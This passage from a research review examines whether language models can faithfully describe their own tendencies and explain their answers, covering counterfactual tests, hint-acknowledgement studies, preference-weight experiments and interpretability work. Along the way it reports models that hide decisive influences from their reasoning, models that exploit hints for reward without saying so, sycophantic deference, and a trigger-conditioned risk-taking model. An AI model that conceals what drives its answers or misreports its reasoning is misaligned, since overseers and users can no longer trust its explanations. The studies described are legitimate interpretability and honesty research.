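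Fine-tuning can teach a model to describe its behaviour, but it also changes that behaviour. The researchers trained each of four models on records of how often it had answered "yes" to groups of questions about itself. They then tested whether each model could predict its "acquiescence gap" on new topics. The gap is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". For example, a model can affirm that it wants power by answering "yes" when asked whether it wants more, or "no" when asked whether it would turn power down.

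Training improved the predictions in every model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation with its own gap rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But training also changed Llama's gap by 27 percentage points, compared with 4 to 12 for the other three models, so its training records no longer matched its behaviour well. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Their correlations support this more clearly for Qwen2.5 72B, whose predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than its new behaviour (0.85), whereas Llama's correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than its old (0.74).

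A trained model can also seem to gain self-knowledge because its behaviour has become closer to that of other models. On demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-descriptions and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training, while the correlation between its behaviour and other models' average rose by 0.12. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14 on this measure, and the models showed no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

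The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, which teaches a model to predict a property of its next reply. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies barely improved (from 0.18 to 0.19). The researchers suggest that a model can simulate itself to predict a single reply, but not to work out how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations, so training can only teach that rate as a separate fact.

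### Stated values that seem to predict conduct

*Strangers to Themselves* cites several studies in which preferences or values did predict behaviour, but not all of them test self-description. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) ranked 3,302 values for each model using its graded replies to ordinary chat questions. A ranking built from most of the questions predicted which of two values the model would favour in the rest, with accuracy from 62% for o4-mini to 88% for Grok-4. The models never stated their values, so the study tested whether some of a model's behaviour predicts the rest. It does show that a model has something about its own values to know, since Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated.

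Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared models' statements with their choices. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, for all pairs of 16 values. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to expose another AI that is faking results when doing so would halt promising medical trials. The stated and inferred rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither correlation is reliably different from zero, but neither suggests that the statements were informative. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their statements, although it came first in their choices. All the leading models in the study put privacy first or second in their choices, so another model's choices would have predicted privacy's rank better than the model's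 own statements did. Chiu and colleagues also used the choices to link values to risky behaviour.

The strongest positive case comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The study paired each of 72 possible donation recipients with every other and asked five frontier models which of the two they preferred. Separate queries asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models could refuse to advise, they refused more often for recipients they preferred less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

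Slama and colleagues did not compare one model's stated preferences with another model's advice, though their data would allow it. The models may have similar preferences, since *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found preferences "generally pretty similar across models" on a different set of options, such as saving human or animal lives. If two models' preferences correlated at 0.9, one model's stated ranking should correlate with the other's advice at about 0.96 × 0.9, or 0.86. A model's own ranking, at 0.96, would predict its advice visibly better, so the result could well pass a comparison between models unless their preferences are almost identical.

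Passing would still not show that the models know their own tendencies. A model asked which recipient it prefers can judge which one is better, and it can make the same judgement when a user asks for advice. On the transparency view, people report their own beliefs in much the same way. The two answers would agree and be specific to the model, even if neither drew on knowledge of how the model behaves.

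The link weakened when the behaviour was less like the question. Slama and colleagues had the models answer reading questions on behalf of a user who would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, with a gap of less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred, while another showed the opposite pattern. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences had no detectable effect, although the researchers warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small effect.

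## Explanations of single answers, tested by changing the input

When a model explains one of its answers, it usually names a cause, and a researcher can change that cause to see whether the answer changes. If the model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, changing the age substantially should change the diagnosis, while changing a detail that the model treats as irrelevant should not. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it compares what the model did with what it would have done if the input had been different.

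GPT-5.2 failed such a test in the study by Mayne and colleagues that introduced NSG. A vehicle was about to kill four men, and the only alternative was to swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. This explanation doesn't mention gender, so swapping the men and the women should have left the decision unchanged. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Its explanation had left out gender, the factor that decided its answer. It had also cited a principle that didn't decide the answer, since the principle applied equally to both versions and the model followed it in only one.

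A single pair of answers can differ by chance, so *Would this change your answer?* samples each version of a prompt 30 times. In one prompt, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always picked it, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was moved to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was equally famous in both positions, so fame cannot explain the difference. Fame might still have contributed to the choice. Ruling that out would have required putting an obscure show first and checking whether the model picked it just as often.

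*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler example to illustrate the possible results. Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to say whether Jordan's motive is to help or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" before "stayed late" and ask the model again.

| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation doesn't mention it |
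|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | Accurate | Decisive factor omitted |
| The answer stays the same | Idle factor cited | Accurate |

Many tests count only the cases in which changing the input changes the answer. Siegel and colleagues showed that a model can pass such tests by mentioning every part of the input in its explanation.

### Hints that models follow but do not mention

The best-known counterfactual tests add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model reports using it. They usually examine the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than an explanation it gives afterwards. Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding biasing cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). As Young recounts, these cues systematically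 shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned the cues.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that were further trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

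Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models in early 2026. Rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are weak evidence of progress since 2025, because they depend heavily on who judges what counts as an acknowledgement. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Brevity may explain part of the gap, since final answers also leave out much else that was in the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

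The test has become less informative for closed models because it needs models that fall for hints, and Mayne and colleagues argue that models stop doing so as they improve. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether reasoning is faithful.

More recent results on open models are mixed. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* asked two models why they had given answers that agreed with a hint. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, though the exam prompts still asked for a brief explanation before the final answer. On exam questions, Qwen3.5-397B attributed its answer to the hint in 38% of cases where the hint had been decisive and 3% where it had not. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 9% and 1%. When the hint was a user's opinion on a moral dispute, each model attributed its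 answer to that opinion in at most 1% of cases.

The researchers also showed the transcripts to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked why the original model had answered as it did. On the moral disputes, Opus always attributed the answer to the user's opinion, whether or not that opinion had changed it. A test that counted only hints that changed the answer would have given Opus a perfect score and the Qwen models almost zero, although neither could distinguish those hints from the ones that made no difference. Opus could distinguish them on the exam questions, where it attributed the answer to the hint in 91% of the cases where the hint had changed Qwen3.5-397B's answer and in 36% of those where it had not.

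### Holding a model to its own explanation

Planted hints test only the factors that researchers think of. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) instead had the model choose the change. In their example, Llama 2 reads a biology graduate's résumé and says that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. The researchers ask it to change at most five words so that it would say yes, and it replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. They then give the edited résumé to the model in a new context window, and it says yes, so its explanation passes.

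Madsen and colleagues call this a self-consistency check, and they designed two others. In one, the model lists the words it needs to reach its answer, and the researchers black them out. In the other, the model blacks out the words itself. If it has identified the right words, it should no longer be able to answer, and the researchers let it reply "unknown". A model could pass by blacking out the whole text, which wouldn't show which words mattered, but the researchers didn't see this happen.

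Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on five open models, using film reviews, questions about short stories, and pairs of texts where the model had to decide whether one followed from the other. No model was reliable throughout. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best when it edited the text, Mistral when it listed the important words, and Falcon 40B when it blacked them out. The largest Llama 2 model passed consistently with edits only on film reviews, and with lists of important words only on the paired texts and the simplest story questions. Rewording the prompts made little difference. They conclude that users cannot trust such explanations in general. These models are now old, so the variation between tasks matters more than the rankings.

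Madsen and colleagues point out that a failed check is weaker evidence than a pass, because another prompt might have drawn out a better explanation. But a pass does not show that the model used any information about itself, since nearly any reader would classify a film review as negative if "terrible" replaced "excellent". They concede that a model would pass without any knowledge of itself if it imitated people well enough when classifying and editing texts. Llama 2's results were also similar whether the prompt asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the text.

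*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning? (2026)* adapts the check by editing the explanation instead of the input. The researchers edit the explanation just enough that it supports a different answer, then give it to the model with the original question in a new context window. If the model switches to the new answer, they count the original explanation as faithful. This is a weaker test of self-description, because a model that follows any explanation in its prompt would pass even if the original explanation had nothing to do with its first answer.

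### Outputs compared with outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, which researchers usually define as whether an explanation accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the answer. The tests compare a model's outputs on specially designed inputs. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree, and the tests would not detect this. Agreement between outputs is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so they propose calling this agreement self-consistency.

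They also ran the existing tests side by side, on 11 open models and five tasks with 100 examples each. Results for the same model varied widely between tests. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 7B's explanations passed between 1% and 65% of the time. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 0% or 100% on several tests because its answers barely respond to changes in the input. It passed every test that required the answer to stay the same and failed those that required it to change.

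Some of this disagreement is expected, because the tests measure different things. Planting a hint tests whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer. Inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning tests whether the answer depends on that reasoning. A model could pass the first test and fail the second by writing reasoning that lists every influence on its answer but doesn't affect the answer. A "faithfulness score" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which test produced it, but the spread in scores doesn't show that every test is bad.

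To get closer to the model's workings, Parcalabescu and Frank devised a measure called CC-SHAP, which needs no altered wording. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, by hiding random sets of words and recording how the answer's probability changes. It then does the same for the explanation. If word $j$ has a share $a_j$ in the answer and $e_j$ in the explanation, the score is

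$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets of shares match and 0 if they are unrelated, and it can fall to −1. Suppose an input has three words, with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the answer and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in the explanation. The score is 0.17 / 0.66, or about 0.26, because the answer rests mainly on the first word and the explanation on the last.

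Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Another difficulty is that a true explanation of an answer need not depend on the input words in the same proportions as the answer did. On three of the tasks, models' average scores ranged only from −0.21 to 0.35, and GPT-2 had the highest score, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing.

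The force of their argument against self-consistency as a criterion depends on what a description is about. "I would have answered differently without your suggestion" is a claim about behaviour, and Li's definition covers behaviour as well as mechanisms. A researcher can test this claim directly by removing the suggestion and comparing the answers.

The objection is decisive for claims about method. Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1 would pass any test of this kind as long as the model adds correctly. If a researcher changed 36 + 59 to 36 + 53, the school method would involve no carry and give 89, but any other correct method would also give 89. The researchers discovered the mismatch only by looking inside the network.

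Most explanations mix the two kinds of claim. When a model writes that it chose B because a professor recommended it, a reader may take this to mean both that the recommendation made a difference and that the model weighed it. If the professor recommends the answer that the model would have given anyway, removing the recommendation changes nothing, and the test counts any mention of it as an error. Yet the model may have relied on the recommendation and merely had another way to reach the same answer. A counterfactual test finds only the factors that made a difference to the answer, so it can miss others that the model used.

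### Explanations that help an observer predict

Another line of work measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks (2025)* gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim, answers yes, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though both answers are right.

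*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced two measures of how well an explanation helps people predict a language model's answers to new inputs. Generality is the variety of new inputs for which the explanation allows a confident guess, and precision is the share of those guesses that are right. Explanations that people found more plausible did not score higher on either measure, so training models to give explanations people like may not make those explanations more informative.

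The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models and found that each model's explanations helped other models predict its answers in related cases. The questions came from real tables of data about patients, employees and others, and each related case differed from the original in at most two features. Qwen3-32B's explanations gave 35.6% of the possible improvement. A perfect predictor would have reached only 77.8%, because the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)* compares the predictions people and models make before and after seeing an explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

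An explanation might help only because any sensible explanation of the same answer would help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Models explained | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Other model's gain as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
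| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were better than the replacements in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the difference was statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as privileged access. Some of the advantage may come from the hidden reasoning that most of these models have access to, but the Gemma models have no hidden reasoning and still showed the advantage. The replacement explanations always came from a different family, so, as with Binder's comparison, a closely related model's explanations might have worked just as well. The table also shows that explanations from a different family gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what these explanations convey is not specific to the model that wrote them.

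Although explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% were so misleading that all five predictors got the related case wrong, as with GPT-5.2's principle about active measures. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with a gain of 6.0%, and most on diagnosing diabetes, with a gain of 42.8%. On the income task, the misleading explanations had more to do with education and occupation than with race or sex. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than that they were hiding their use of sensitive traits.

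*Would this change your answer?* found no such benefit on a harder kind of case. An automated system searched a model's replies to ordinary user requests for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. The study then tested whether models' explanations of such behaviour helped others predict the effect of an edit. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8.

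The two studies are compatible. For a table with a dozen features, an explanation naming the two or three most important ones is useful, and a well-informed outsider could often name the same ones. An odd mistake in a long conversation could have many causes, and strong predictors already do well from the transcript alone. Unfortunately, users most need explanations when behaviour is surprising.

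### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used simulatability as a training target. A model reasons about a question and answers it, and a second model, the simulator, uses that reasoning to predict the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. Training reinforces reasoning that leads to a correct prediction and discourages reasoning that doesn't. When the original reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the simulator predicts correctly.

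In one set of experiments, the changed version removed a planted hint. Hase and Potts scored the simulator by

$$\sqrt{\text{hit rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

where a hit is a case in which it correctly detects the hint's influence. Reasoning that always claims to follow hints scores zero, and so does reasoning that never does. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four datasets. On one of them, the hit rate rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%.

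One question came from a user who had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving and thought this was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion but justified agreeing with her by saying the offence was minor. After training, it was as sycophantic as before but acknowledged that it was deferring to her. It argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

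The benefits did not extend far beyond planted hints. When the changed version was a related question on the same subject, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. In another experiment, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have improved on both.

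Even without this training, models may be able to identify more of these influences than their explanations mention. Hase and Potts found that describing the test to Qwen3-235B made its reasoning more informative, though much less so than training did. Cheah and colleagues tested more directly whether models can identify influences that their explanations omit. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted phrase had changed their decision, and the correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the same models explained their decisions, they tended to leave out the phrases they could identify as influential. They began to mention these phrases reliably only after the researchers rewarded them for doing so.

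## Preferences planted by fine-tuning

Researchers testing a model's explanation of an answer usually don't know in advance what caused the answer. They can avoid this problem by planting a known cause through fine-tuning, such as Gregor Samsa's random weights for washing machines, and then asking the model about it in a fresh context window.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) used this design to plant broad tendencies. They fine-tuned models to prefer risky options, to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other person to say a secret word without noticing. The risk examples contained only choices, with no option labeled as risky, but models trained on them could describe themselves as risk-seeking.

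Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments on open models, adjusting only one component of a single layer in each network. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They classed all the replies about risk as self-aware, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those about the secret words "ring" and "spring". The effect was specific to the planted behaviour. When they applied the internal change that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking to questions about code, only about 20% of the replies counted as self-aware.

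However, a one-word description such as "risky" carries little information. The model has only two plausible answers, and training that pushed it towards the idea of risk might be enough to produce the word. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this kind of untrained self-awareness as unreliable.

### Five weights for each of a hundred characters

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models to report their preferences as numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The models trained on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights.

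The example below shows how the weights work. The two hotels come from a prompt in the later study by Atkinson and colleagues, where the character is Prometheus, but the weights and the range of each attribute are invented. The difference column gives hotel A's value minus hotel B's, as a share of the attribute's range.

| Attribute | Hotel A | Hotel B | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference |
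|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | 2.8 miles | 4.9 miles | −0.21 | 80 | −16.8 |
| Room size | 458 sq ft | 428 sq ft | 0.06 | −20 | −1.2 |
| Guest rating | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.30 | −40 | −12.0 |
| Noise | 37 dB | 46 dB | −0.30 | 100 | −30.0 |
| Age of building | 0 years | 2 years | −0.04 | 30 | −1.2 |

The last column adds up to −61.2. A positive total favours hotel A and a negative one favours hotel B, so this Prometheus chooses hotel B. You would not predict that from common sense, because hotel B is further out, smaller, worse rated, noisier and older.

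A fine-tuned model may not learn these weights exactly, so the researchers have to measure the ones it uses. Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices for every character, each in its own context window, and fitted a logistic regression to the results. In its simplest form, the regression assumes that the model chooses option A with probability

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i d_i}}$$

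where $d_i$ is the difference between the options on attribute $i$. It then finds the weights $\beta_i$ that make the observed choices most likely. These measured weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked.

The researchers then showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told the models not to state a choice, so the choice could not serve as a clue to the weights. They asked ten times per character and averaged the replies. The stated weights correlated with the measured ones at .54 for GPT-4o (95% interval .47 to .62) and .50 for GPT-4o mini (.42 to .59).

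Invented reports about Prometheus give a sense of how good a correlation of .54 is.

| | Distance | Size | Rating | Noise | Age | Correlation with actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weights | 80 | −20 | −40 | 100 | 30 | |
| A model's report | 60 | 40 | −30 | 50 | −50 | .54 |
| A common-sense guess | −60 | 50 | 100 | −80 | −40 | −.96 |

The model's report has the right sign for three attributes and the wrong sign for room size and age, but it would still predict the choice of hotel B. The published figure of .54 covers all 500 weights, so the reports were probably better than this for some characters and worse for others.

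Guesses based on common sense are badly wrong for Prometheus, but they would be mostly right for a character whose random weights happened to favour quiet, central hotels. Over 100 characters, these successes and failures should roughly cancel out. But fine-tuned models might keep some of their original tastes, and common-sense guesses would then be partly right. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models the same questions. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o mini. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims that models introspect, call Plunkett and colleagues' finding the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

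### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The researchers used the weights they had originally set as the correct answers, rather than those the models had learned. The learned weights might deviate toward common sense, and the researchers did not want the models to improve just by learning to report those deviations.

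People's stated and actual weights correlate at up to about .80, as Morris and colleagues found for rental homes. People reach that level without being shown the correct weights for dozens of similar cases, so the comparison favors the models.

The training also helped the models report preferences that had not been planted. The researchers introduced 100 new characters with new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals, and had the models choose as they thought each character would. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation between stated and measured weights from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini.

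This result shows that the training carries over to new decisions, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result with random weights. Guessing what Valjean would want in a cereal is a kind of common sense, so another model that knows the character might guess the weights about as well. The experiment had no outside baseline to test this.

Training on examples of correct reports may also have taught the models how to use the scale. Before that training, a model asked how heavily it weighted noise might answer 60 because noise matters to its choices, when the correct answer is −60 because it prefers quiet. Learning this convention would raise the correlation even if the model's introspection had not improved. A fair test would first teach the scale using characters whose weights are stated in the prompt.

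Other work on preferences that models already have is less encouraging. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that two models' choices between options with several attributes were largely predictable from their other choices. But when the models named the attribute that had decided a choice, their answers only partly matched the attributes inferred from their choices.

### Causal bypassing

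Morris and Plunkett, two of the four researchers behind *Self-Interpretability*, later set out causal bypassing as the main objection to designs like their own. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), they point out that fine-tuning a model to take risks might also store the fact "I am risk-seeking" in its parameters. If the model then stopped taking risks, the stored fact would remain and the model would go on reporting it. Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility, that the behaviour and the report are "two different effects of the same training data".

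Random weights and fresh context windows don't remove this problem, because training could still have stored Samsa's tastes twice, once in a form that guides choices and once in a form the model can state. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

Morris and Plunkett care whether a model is repeating a stored fact about itself or reporting the tendency at work, because stored facts may fail in new situations. Training cannot supply a fact for every situation a model will meet. For example, a model that learned to gamble on lotteries might be cautious with medical advice. It would describe itself as risk-seeking in both cases if it were repeating a stored fact, but its description would change if it depended on the tendency at work in each case.

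To rule out bypassing, researchers need an intervention that changes the state and could not plausibly make the report accurate in any other way. Fine-tuning is poorly suited to this because it adjusts many parameters at once, and nobody knows all the effects.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a more precise method to plant a preference. They trained a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations, that made Gemma 3 12B choose risky or safe options without changing any of its parameters. With the vector added, the model also described itself correctly, at least as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model for safe choices also amounted to adding roughly one vector, which pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the model already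 had a general concept of risk or safety that many of its circuits use, and that training only strengthened it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey takes this result as a sign that models know their tendencies partly through an introspective mechanism. The result does make it less likely that training stored the behaviour and the description separately, because one small change produced both. But that change could push the model towards the concept of risk, making it more likely to choose risky options and, separately, to use the word "risky" when describing itself. The description would then resemble a model's report that it is "thinking about love" while researchers stimulate its neurons. It would be true, but it would not depend on any tendency in the model's choices.

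Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned to do so almost perfectly, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had such a trigger. Strengthening a model's concept of risk would not help it to report that its risk-taking depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues had better results with triggers, so the failure may not be general.

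### Where the network stores the preferences

Preference weights planted by fine-tuning are a better place to look for grounding, because a general push towards one concept can't easily explain a report of five unrelated numbers. Atkinson, Plunkett and colleagues examined the internals of models trained on such weights. They reasoned that if a report is grounded, the same parts of the network should produce both the choices and the report.

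Five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were trained on choices alone. The training changed only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a model's layers. Before training, all but the smallest model described their choices better than chance, probably because their choices and their reports both followed common sense. Training on random preference weights disrupted this agreement. All five models learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between intended and measured weights, but only the largest began to recover its earlier accuracy in describing its choices.

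After adjusting the training settings, the researchers compared two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the 32-billion-parameter model. At the earlier checkpoint, the model's measured weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its measured weights at only 0.25. At the later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The two versions therefore made similar choices, but only the later one could describe them accurately, even though none of the training examples contained a report.

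The early version had some information about its weights. When the model wrote out its reasoning before reporting them, its accuracy stayed fairly high throughout training. The reasoning may have let it work through a choice and identify what mattered, which it could not do when it had to state the weights immediately. This evidence comes from a single training run.

To find where each version stored the preferences, the researchers removed the adapter from the model's 64 layers step by step, working from either end, and noted where the choices and reports stopped tracking the intended weights. In the later version, this point came five or six layers earlier in the network. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so preferences stored in a late layer may still affect the choice between "A" and "B" but come too late for the layers that would put them into words. This is the researchers'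 hypothesis, and they don't know why the preferences move.

They tested the hypothesis on Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that could not describe its preferences after they trained every layer. They now trained only the early layers and froze the rest. Models with 10, 15 or 20 trainable layers described themselves much more accurately than models whose later layers were also trained, and they still chose well. Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might have explained the improvement, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only the later layers trainable. The reports' accuracy was then about zero or negative, so the position of the trainable layers mattered, not just their number.

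This is stronger evidence than the comparison between checkpoints, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences, and the accuracy of its reports changed as predicted. It also makes one version of the bypassing objection less plausible, namely that training stored a second copy of the preferences for the model to report. There is no obvious reason for such a copy to form only when the later layers were frozen.

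### Comparing how a model chooses with how it reports

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could identify accurate reporters without reading any reports. They took the early and late checkpoints as fixed bases and trained a small new adapter on each, for a character that neither had seen. The two adapters in a pair had the same character, data and settings. They kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well and gave reports in a valid format, and in which accuracy was above 0.9 on the late base and below 0.3 on the early one.

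For each model, they estimated how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the model's choices. They turned the adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and traced the change in the model's output back to the parts responsible. They repeated the procedure for the model's reports, then compared the two lists of contributions using the same cosine formula as CC-SHAP, in which 1 is a perfect match. They called the result attribution similarity.

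The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate models' reports seem to have drawn on the layers where preferences are usually found, while the preferences that guided their choices were in later layers.

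These scores only estimate the effect of removing a part, so the researchers also removed parts. They ranked the adapter's components by importance for one task, either choosing or reporting, then switched off all but the top few and tested the model on the other task. If both tasks rely on the same components, the top components for one should restore much of the model's ability to do the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

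### How far this answers the objection

Morris and Plunkett's test is whether a model's report would change if its disposition did. The component experiment comes close to this test, because in the accurate models the same components carry the preferences into both choices and reports. A model with independent copies of the preferences, one for choices and one for reports, should not show this overlap.

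The answer is less complete if the report is meant to describe how the model chooses, rather than what it has stored about the character. Suppose training stored "Prometheus likes noise" once, and the model uses this both to choose a hotel and to report his tastes. Deleting the stored preference would change both. But if someone altered a later step in the choice so that the model always picked the option Prometheus liked less, its choices would reverse while its reports stayed the same. The report is grounded in the stored preference but not in the process that turns it into a choice. Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared immediate cause as evidence of grounding, which is reasonable for preferences. Such evidence would be less convincing for a claim about method, such as Haiku's claim to have carried the 1.

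The comparison also confounds accuracy with checkpoint, since every accurate model was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint. The similarity score might therefore reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. The researchers looked for the same relationship among 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which described some characters much better than others. Similarity and accuracy correlated at only 0.197 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.375). They treat this as a preliminary sign of a relationship rather than a finding in its own right.

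The score also cannot reliably classify a single model. The standard deviations were 0.26 for the accurate group and 0.10 for the inaccurate one, so the groups overlap. If the scores were normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.2 would misclassify about 29% of the accurate models and 12% of the inaccurate ones.

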